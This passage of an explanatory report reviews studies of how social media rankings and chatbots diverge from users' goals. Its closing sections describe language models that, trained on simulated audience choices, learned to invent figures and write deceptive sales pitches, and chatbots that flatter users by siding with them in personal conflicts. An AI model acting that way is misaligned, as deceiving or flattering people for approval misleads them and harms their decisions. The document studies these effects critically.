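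They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random and make it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. They then asked the same question again, but this time all the other participating students at the university would also be asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to deactivate together, themselves included. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for users:

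| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

With non-users included, the amounts in the last row rise to $43 and $9. A student who leaves alone misses what their friends share on the platform, which wouldn't happen if everyone left. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. Kleinberg and colleagues' model excludes this effect of other people's use because it holds the outside option, W, fixed. If other people's use lowers W, a student can be right to open the app every day and still wish it didn't exist.

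The last question depended on a mass deactivation that students might not have expected to happen. It would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed a more negative value on the platform, so doubt probably made the estimates less negative than they should have been.

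When the researchers asked students in a survey whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. When money was at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, so the two methods rank the apps in opposite order. Only 5% of students wanted a world without map apps, which suggests they weren't simply hostile to technology. College students are an unusually connected group, and the figures may be quite different for people whose friends aren't all on one platform.

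A trap of this kind can arise without an optimiser such as a ranking algorithm. Bursztyn and colleagues also surveyed people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, and 44% would have preferred a world without any of those brands. The method measures whether people want a product to exist, so it is poor evidence on whether the product's feed has drifted from what users want.

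### Working backwards from behaviour

All of these methods require researchers to recruit people or interrupt them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate value from behaviour that Twitter already recorded. They studied notifications recommending tweets. A user could open the tweet, reply, share it, watch its video or click "See less often". Users seldom click "See less often", but its meaning is fairly clear, so the method uses it as an anchor. Milli and colleagues assume that nobody clicks it on a notification they value, and they start from even odds that a user values any given notification.

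Suppose that 1% of all notifications get a "See less often" (an invented figure). By assumption, all of these complaints come from the half that users don't value, so the rate within that half is 2%. If the rate among notifications that users replied to is only 0.2%, then a tenth of those must be unvalued, and a reply implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification. In general, if complaints and other behaviours are unrelated except through value:

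P(valued | behaviour) = 1 − ½ × (complaint rate given that behaviour / overall complaint rate)

If the complaint rate among notifications that users clicked on is 3%, the formula gives a probability of −50%, which is impossible. Something like this happened with the real data. The simplest version of the model produced negative values for almost every behaviour. A second version recognised that users have to open a tweet before they can reply to it, but most behaviours still appeared to be signs that users didn't value the notification. The reason was that people tend to look at a tweet before complaining about it, so clicks and complaints go together. The full model allows for this:

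| Behaviour | Probability of value, ignoring that people look before they complain | Probability of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The full model also accounts for combinations that a fixed set of weights would miss. If a notification brought someone into the app and they then stayed active for a long time, the probability that they valued the notification is 0.91. If they were already in the app when they clicked, the probability is 0.64, since they might have stayed anyway.

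In the model that Milli and colleagues built, changing one assumption about when people complain turned most behaviours from bad signs into good ones. They chose the final version because its results matched what they expected, for example that a favourite is a better sign than a click. That is a sensible check, but it means the method can do little to overturn those expectations. To fit the model, they also had to estimate how often people click on notifications they value, so they assumed that users valued none of the notifications that Twitter sent at random and half of those that its algorithm chose. This assumes much of what a study of divergence is meant to find out. If the algorithm had learned to pick clickbait, the extra clicks would count as evidence of value, a problem that Milli and colleagues warn about.

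### One feed, five results

Suppose that researchers try all five methods on the guitar feed and get these results, which are invented:

| Method | Result | Does the feed look aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether each video was worth the time | 4.4 out of 5 | Yes |
| Have users build an ideal feed | 3 of their top 10 videos are in the feed's top 10 | No |
| Offer a free nightly limit | Viewing falls by a fifth | No |
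| Ask how users value the feed's existence | They would need $15 to let it vanish for everyone for a month | Yes |
| Infer value from behaviour | Users value 85% of videos | Yes |

All five results can be accurate at once. Users like nearly every clip and rarely complain about something that made them laugh, but they would choose more lessons and would like to stop earlier. Few of their friends use the feed, so they wouldn't feel left out without it, and they would rather have a flawed feed than none.

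A company that chose its method after seeing this table could report that its users were well served, and a critic could report the opposite. The choice of method should depend on the complaint. If the student's complaint is about bedtime, the limit is the relevant test, and a high average rating doesn't address it. If the complaint is that lessons have disappeared, the limit is the wrong test because it measures only how long people watch.

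### Ranking by the answers

A platform that trusts one of these measures more than viewing time might optimise it. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they already used surveys about single items in this way. A company can't survey everyone about every post, so it trains a model to predict the answers and adds the prediction to the ranking score. This model is much like the reward model behind a chatbot and can fail in the same ways.

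The predictions are weak, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. In the earlier example of choosing the best of a thousand videos, a feed that ranked videos by their true value could deliver one 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If predictions and answers follow normal distributions, a feed that picks the highest prediction at that correlation delivers one about 0.65 standard deviations above the average. That is still better than chance, and small gains add up over millions of users.

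In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It later trained a model on a small button for dismissing posts. Ranking with that model raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. The second result is more convincing evidence that users benefited, because Facebook optimised one signal and checked the outcome with another. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this.

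Ranking for quality tends to reduce engagement before increasing it. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Facebook did the opposite, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Both cases involve quality scores for posts rather than surveys, but the timing matters for both methods. Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a company could reject a change that would have served both its users and its own revenue, even if nobody there preferred the worse feed.

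People can also game the new signals. Cunningham and colleagues say that users strategically report or block posts to push them down in other people's feeds, and that some platforms therefore limit how much these signals count. Random surveys are harder to abuse because nobody can choose to receive one. But the ranking uses predicted answers, and creators could learn which features raise the prediction. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) therefore recommends considering how easily creators can game a signal, as well as how closely it tracks value and how noisy it is.

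Companies can game surveys too. Staff can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but a question chosen this way makes a decision the company had already made look as if it came from users.

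### Asking during use

At most of the workshop's platforms, only a few per cent of users adjusted their feed with anything other than the follow button. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) try to solve this with a browser extension that asks users for feedback as they scroll through YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension occasionally asks whether a video fits. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, it may suggest avoiding video games.

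Compass then changes the feed without YouTube's cooperation. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and "watches" and likes them so that YouTube will recommend similar ones. It can also insert videos directly into the feed and remove unwanted ones.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people. Eight used the full system, and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. With the full system, 49.3% of videos matched what people had asked to see more of, and those videos took up 58.7% of watch time. In the other group, the figures were 20.3% and 21.0%. People with the full system refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the extension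 existed. The feeds were about equally varied in both groups, and people found the two versions similarly easy to use.

There was no significant difference in how much unwanted content people saw. The main result is also less independent than it looks, because it is based on the share of matching videos, which Compass works to increase. Participants' own ratings provide a separate check. Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study had only 15 participants, so it could have missed a real benefit. They were recruited largely through personal connections, and some of their enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

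Compass also changed what the old signals meant. Its users clicked like and dislike much more often, because a click could prompt the system to suggest a preference. YouTube's records of what these people watched also included videos that had played unwatched in a background tab. That hardly matters for eight people, but if millions used such a tool, viewing time would become a worse guide to what people want, both for YouTube and for the creators who study their view counts.

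Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or restaurants in New York, and seldom asked for changes in pacing or in their compulsive use. The guitar student could install Compass, ask for chord lessons and get a feed full of them, but still be watching at half past twelve.

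## What do experiments on social media and video feeds show?

To find out how much ranking contributes to the gap between feeds and users' goals, researchers have to compare a ranked feed with an alternative, such as the same platform's posts in chronological order. Outside researchers have tested Twitter (now X) in this way more thoroughly than any other platform.

### Rating the tweets that Twitter chose

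*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's engagement ranking with 806 American users. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them, while covering the page. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in shuffled order and rated how angry the author was, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

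This is how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, compared with 52% of those in the chronological list. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. After reading the algorithm's political tweets, participants felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

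Readers felt a little happier after reading the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because Twitter tests its rankings for their effect on retention and people presumably return to things they enjoy.

Twitter's own trials had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. For political tweets, then, users' revealed and stated preferences conflict. For tweets in general they agree, but the engagement ranking's advantage in stated preference is only 0.06 standard deviations, which is small for a personalised system compared with a feed that shows the latest tweets first.

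The audit doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking. The algorithm could pick tweets from accounts that the participant didn't follow, and the chronological list couldn't, which may partly explain why participants were unenthusiastic about the algorithm's political tweets. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they gave each tweet more attention than someone scrolling would.

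Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 X users and their personal values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study that Stanford HAI described. They avoided the problem with strangers' posts by considering only accounts that participants already followed, and measured which of those accounts' posts the algorithm promoted. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated with participants' own values at 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated with them at −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

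Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible for the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. For Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. This is probably because people often reply to argue. In 2023, the platform gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who often argues with posts about immigration may be shown more of them. This would also explain why the mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), since the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better.

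This account is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested it with an experiment. They analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few were replies. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so the algorithm may not be misaligned with everyone.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third list from participants' answers. From each person's twenty or so tweets, they took the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, and they left readers happier.

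Some of that improvement comes from the survey's design, because participants annoyed by a tweet could report the annoyance and reject the tweet on the same screen. The result is still evidence against the idea that people want to be angry and would say so in a survey.

The fall in hostility was one-sided. The new list contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the engagement ranking did, but about as many attacks on the other side. It also contained fewer tweets from the other party, and readers felt no warmer towards their opponents than after the engagement ranking. The engagement ranking had shown people more from the other side than the chronological list did (16% of political tweets, against 11%). A platform that switched to stated preferences might therefore make its users calmer while strengthening their echo chambers.

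How far this would happen on a real platform is uncertain. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. People might welcome polite posts from their opponents if the list contained any. In Kim and colleagues' study, the feeds that young adults built kept about as much content from the other side as the engagement ranking did.

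Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When a participant rated two tweets equally, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This removed much of the hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the participant's own side. The feed also matched stated preferences just as well, because the rule only chose between tweets the participant had rated the same.

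Asking about preferences in more depth may help too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers generated feeds from interviews with people about what they wanted. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time, preferred a baseline feed that didn't use the interviews 29% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. When people instead set out their preferences manually in a structured format, the resulting feed nearly tied with the baseline, at 33% to 28%.

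### Switching the ranking off

If engagement ranking makes people angrier at their opponents, removing it should make them less angry. The largest test of this took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to three months of either the normal feed or one that showed the newest posts first.

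People with a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, people with the normal feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which works out to about 21% less time than the normal-feed group. Some of the time saved went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The guitar student could easily do the same and spend an evening saved from one feed on another.

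On Facebook, the chronological feed also changed the content users saw. It cut uncivil posts by 43%, but raised political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Engagement ranking had therefore been promoting some uncivil posts and holding back some content from untrustworthy sources.

Three months with the chronological feed had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes, including how polarised they were, or on how much they knew about politics. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other showing less from politically like-minded sources, didn't measurably reduce polarisation either.

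Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics had the final say over what they published, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded that Meta had influenced the project's agenda in ways that limited its independence. He still called the studies rigorous.

A chronological feed may also be the wrong alternative to compare with engagement ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* argues that people built their lists of pages, groups and friends expecting an algorithm to sort through them. Without one, they see every post from every group they ever joined, and whoever posts most often takes up the most space. Someone who gives up on that feed has shown only that they prefer engagement ranking to no sorting.

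### Switching it on

A feed algorithm's effects may persist in people who have used it for years, even after it is switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023 they recruited 4,965 active American users, of whom about three-quarters were using the algorithmic feed and a quarter the chronological one. They randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This amounted to two experiments, one switching the algorithm off and the other switching it on.

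Among the people who started on the chronological feed, these were the results:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected party loyalty, hostility between the parties or life satisfaction.

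One possible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, whose share of the feed fell from 27% to 11%. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Similarly, if a year of recommendations has left the guitar student following eleven feuding guitarists, a chronological feed will still show their feuds.

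This makes the Facebook and Instagram experiment less reassuring, because switching the ranking on could have an effect even though switching it off had no detectable one. The Twitter audit may also understate how much the ranking had changed what people saw, because its chronological list came from accounts they followed, some of which they had found through the algorithm.

The asymmetry may have another explanation. The algorithmic feed is the default, so the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues found that adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who look for the setting may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't record. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and the researchers had to rely on most participants' word that they had kept to the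 feed they were assigned.

Even so, this is good evidence that a feed in everyday use can change what people choose to see, which is one of the things that must be true if, as Russell claims, recommenders gain from changing their users. It doesn't show that these users became more predictable or that X's system gained from changing them. The researchers also didn't ask whether people were glad to have found the accounts they newly followed. Following an account is a more deliberate act than watching whatever comes next, so a defender of revealed preference could reasonably say that the algorithm had introduced people to something they liked. The experiment can't separate the effect of engagement ranking from the effect of any political preference of X's owner.

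### Does YouTube lead or follow?

For years, critics said that YouTube's recommendations drew ordinary viewers towards extreme politics. Viewing records can't settle this, because someone who watches a lot of far-right videos may have followed recommendations or sought the videos out. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separates these two explanations by using automated accounts that copy real people.

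They took sequences of 120 videos that Americans had watched on their computers. Four bots each watched the first 60 videos of a sequence, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then carried on with the 60 videos that the real person watched next. The others followed fixed rules. One always took the top recommendation beside the video, another picked at random from that sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video for partisanship by its channel and calculated:

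preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

A positive number means that the person watched more partisan material than YouTube would have recommended. The researchers repeated this for 125 viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right content. For people who watched mostly centrist videos, the bots ended up watching videos about as partisan as the person did. For far-right viewers, the bots moved to more moderate videos than the person chose, and the gap was largest for the most partisan viewers.

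The researchers also had bots switch from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few after 90.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a passive viewer who clicks on whatever comes next ends up an extremist, at least for the period studied. But in 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content and misinformation, and said that this had cut viewing of such material by 50 to 70%. The bots ran in 2023, so they may have tested a recommender that YouTube had already corrected. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that nobody outside the company can rebuild the old one to check.

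The study's definition of preference is also broad. Any viewing that the recommender's rules don't reproduce counts as the user's own choice, even if the person watched on impulse and regretted it, or acquired the taste from recommendations three years earlier. And measuring partisanship misses other ways a feed can go wrong. If a bot copied the guitar student, its recommendations could contain nothing partisan even though the lessons had disappeared.

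An experiment with human viewers found a similar result for politics. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers altered real YouTube recommendations so that people chose each new video from four options. In the slanted version, three of the four mostly took the same political side as the last video, while in the balanced version the sides were evenly split. The slanted version had little effect on polarisation. But participants watched at most five videos in a single session, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

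### Rewriting the ranking

Experiments that only switch a ranking on or off can't show which part of it causes harm. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithm but changed the position of hostile or antidemocratic political posts, such as those expressing support for political violence. Their browser extension used a language model to find these posts in each participant's feed. For a week in summer 2024, it pushed them far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

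The full experiment had 1,256 participants. Those who saw less hostility rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, seeing less hostility also reduced anger by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four. The effect on emotions was gone by the final survey.

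Removing the hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But the test was not very sensitive, so this doesn't establish that X could cut hostility without losing engagement. Among people who saw more hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this doubling wasn't statistically significant.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation of why feeds contain so much hostility. If the finding holds more widely, ranking by engagement would favour political posts in general, and it would be less clear why it should favour hostile ones.

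The biggest trial of alternative rankings ran from September 2024 to February 2025. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five new rankings with the platforms' own in the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans who used these sites on a computer. Two of the five promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added posts that defied party stereotypes, one added political posts likely to interest both parties, and one added news from a range of credible outlets.

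With all five rankings pooled, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. On the long-term trend, American polarisation rises by roughly that much in two and a half years. The effect is small, at 0.027 standard deviations, and is one of only three significant results among the ten main outcomes. Well-being, political knowledge and support for political violence didn't change.

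The effect on usage depended on the platform. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't the best possible one for time spent, since outsiders with a browser extension improved on it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. However, the extension didn't cover phone use, so some of the extra time on X could have shifted from people's phones.

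Despite the improvement, users reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes, perhaps because news is often grim and few people enjoy having their preconceptions questioned. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and pushed down outrage reduced polarisation without a significant decline in users' experience.

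A feed can therefore become better for society but slightly worse for its user. This makes polarisation a poor measure of how far a feed has drifted from what its users want. Someone may want, even after long reflection, to read furious attacks on the other party, and a feed that supplies them serves that person's goals while harming society.

### What happens when everyone has the same feed?

In all of these experiments, a few thousand people at most got a different feed while everyone else on the platform kept the usual one. A person whose ranking has been switched off still sees what their friends share, and their friends found much of it through the algorithm. People who post for a living also keep writing for the ranking that everyone else has. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen if outrage no longer brought posters a larger audience.

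*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) uses a model and controlled experiments to study rankings that respond to earlier users' engagement, so that what one person clicks on affects what the next person sees. Combining personalisation with rewards for engagement in these rankings made audiences more polarised and increased their consumption of extreme content. Experiments that alter each person's feed separately would miss this kind of effect.

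Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to do more good if a whole platform adopted them, because less polarised users would share less polarising content and people who post would have a reason to be constructive. This seems plausible, though people could also learn to imitate whatever a classifier recognises as compassion.

The trials were also too short. The longest lasted six months, which is probably enough time for users to get used to a new ranking, but not for the accounts they follow and the authors who write for them to adjust. A short trial can even show an effect in the wrong direction, as Facebook's test of a ranking without quality terms would have if it had ended after a month.

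The evidence is also thinnest for the kind of feed the guitar student uses, because most of the research concerns political posts on desktop computers. On the Chinese short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a typical user receives about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. Ratings of twenty tweets are weak evidence about use on that scale.

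The best evidence about what users want comes from the Twitter audit. It supports a fairly narrow claim, that engagement ranking selected political tweets that users said they wanted less than the tweets it displaced. The trials that lasted for weeks or months mostly measured usage, politics and mood. To test the student's complaint, researchers would have to ask people in January what they hoped to get from a feed, randomly assign them to different rankings, and ask in June how many chords they had learned and when they had been going to bed.

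## What happens when language models are trained or selected for approval, sales or return visits?

A language model writes its own material, whereas a video feed can only choose among videos that people have already made. If flattery or invented details make a model's messages more popular, training it for popularity can teach it to supply them. This happened to Williams and colleagues' chatbots when simulated users rated them. Sellers, political campaigns and chatbot companies have reasons to train models this way. A company can get a similar result indirectly by releasing whichever version of a model brings people back most often.

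### Training a model to win over customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025; listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. They had instructions to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or article.

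GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. One sample biography is of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model being studied wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and the characters gave their thoughts on both and chose one.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each character thought of the two messages. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task.

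El and Zou used GPT-4o to check every message for misbehaviour. It checked sales pitches for practices that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. For "disinformation", it checked for any figure that wasn't in the source. El and Zou also labelled 100 messages by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 88.

The headline results are that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are the absolute rates behind the reported increases in misbehaviour:

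| Misbehaviour | Model and method | Before training | After training | Contests won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | 52.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | 52.4% |
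| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 57.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | 57.5% |

The "6.3% more sales" figure means that a Llama model trained with rejection fine-tuning beat its untrained version in 56.3% of contests, where an even match would be 50%. That model's share of deceptive pitches rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The 14.0% rise in deception comes from the Llama model trained with text feedback. The paper's headline election result also combines two models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

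The sales result is weak. An increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o scored each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The social media result is much stronger. The number of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, and all three rounds of scoring gave similar results. In one post, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts, however, became more popular with the audience while the share with invented figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

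El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies. Misbehaviour rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 with the first audience. The trained models won over the second audience about as easily as the first, and often more easily, which suggests that they didn't need to invent figures to be popular. Only deceptive pitches and populist language increased across both models, both methods and both audiences.

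The simulated customers never saw the product, so they couldn't do what a real customer could and return a watch case that was pitched as silicone but turned out to be something else. El and Zou accept that real people might punish fabrication and so reduce the problem. The experiment also lacked a control model trained on messages picked without regard to the audience's choices, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself.

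"Moloch's Bargain" attributes the misbehaviour to market competition, but during training the two rival messages came from the same model. A company with no competitors could produce the same drift by training on what its customers prefer. The experiment is better evidence that a model can pick up deceptive habits from an audience's choices, even when it is told to be truthful and isn't rewarded for deception as such.

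### Advice that takes the user's side

By 2023, researchers had linked sycophancy to human ratings. That year, Mrinank Sharma and others found that people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. Most early research concerned factual claims, where a wrong answer is fairly easy to spot, but there may be no agreed answer when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, in 51% of cases, the models said the poster was not in the wrong.

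This figure alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement, because a coin toss would have cleared half of them. Cheng and colleagues' comparison on ordinary requests for advice is more informative, because human advisers had answered the same questions. The models endorsed what the person had done 47% more than the humans did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune a figure of 49% for the later version of the study, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

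To find out how such advice affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unjustified and unacceptable.

People who talked to the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Training on ratings or selecting for return visits would therefore favour the flattering version.

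The experiment compared a chatbot that flattered people with one that scolded them, but included no third chatbot that weighed both sides, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from people's reaction to being scolded. The researchers also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some may have had nothing to apologise for. A separate experiment with 804 people partly addresses the second problem. It used invented dilemmas based on posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the effects on beliefs and willingness to apologise were larger.

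Neither experiment followed people up to see whether they apologised or lost a friend. The lead author, Myra Cheng, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026), but a study of single conversations can't show whether this happens.

Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Someone who wants an impartial opinion, mistakes flattery for one and rates it highly hasn't expressed a preference for flattery. A defender of revealed preference could say that people like having a friend who takes their side, and that a chatbot may as well be that friend, but this would be more convincing if people knew they were being flattered.

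### Ratings before and after people act

A rating given during a conversation can't take account of what happens next. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for cases where this matters in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. They searched for conversations that could "disempower" users in one of three ways:

- Distorted beliefs: the chatbot confirms something false or unfounded, for example that colleagues and the police are conspiring against the user.
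- Distorted value judgements: the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is "toxic", and accepts the verdict.
- Distorted actions: the user hands over a personal decision, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for distorted beliefs.

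The researchers then graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

| Type of distortion | The conversation could cause it | The user seems to have acted on it or adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
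| Actions | Above average | Below average |

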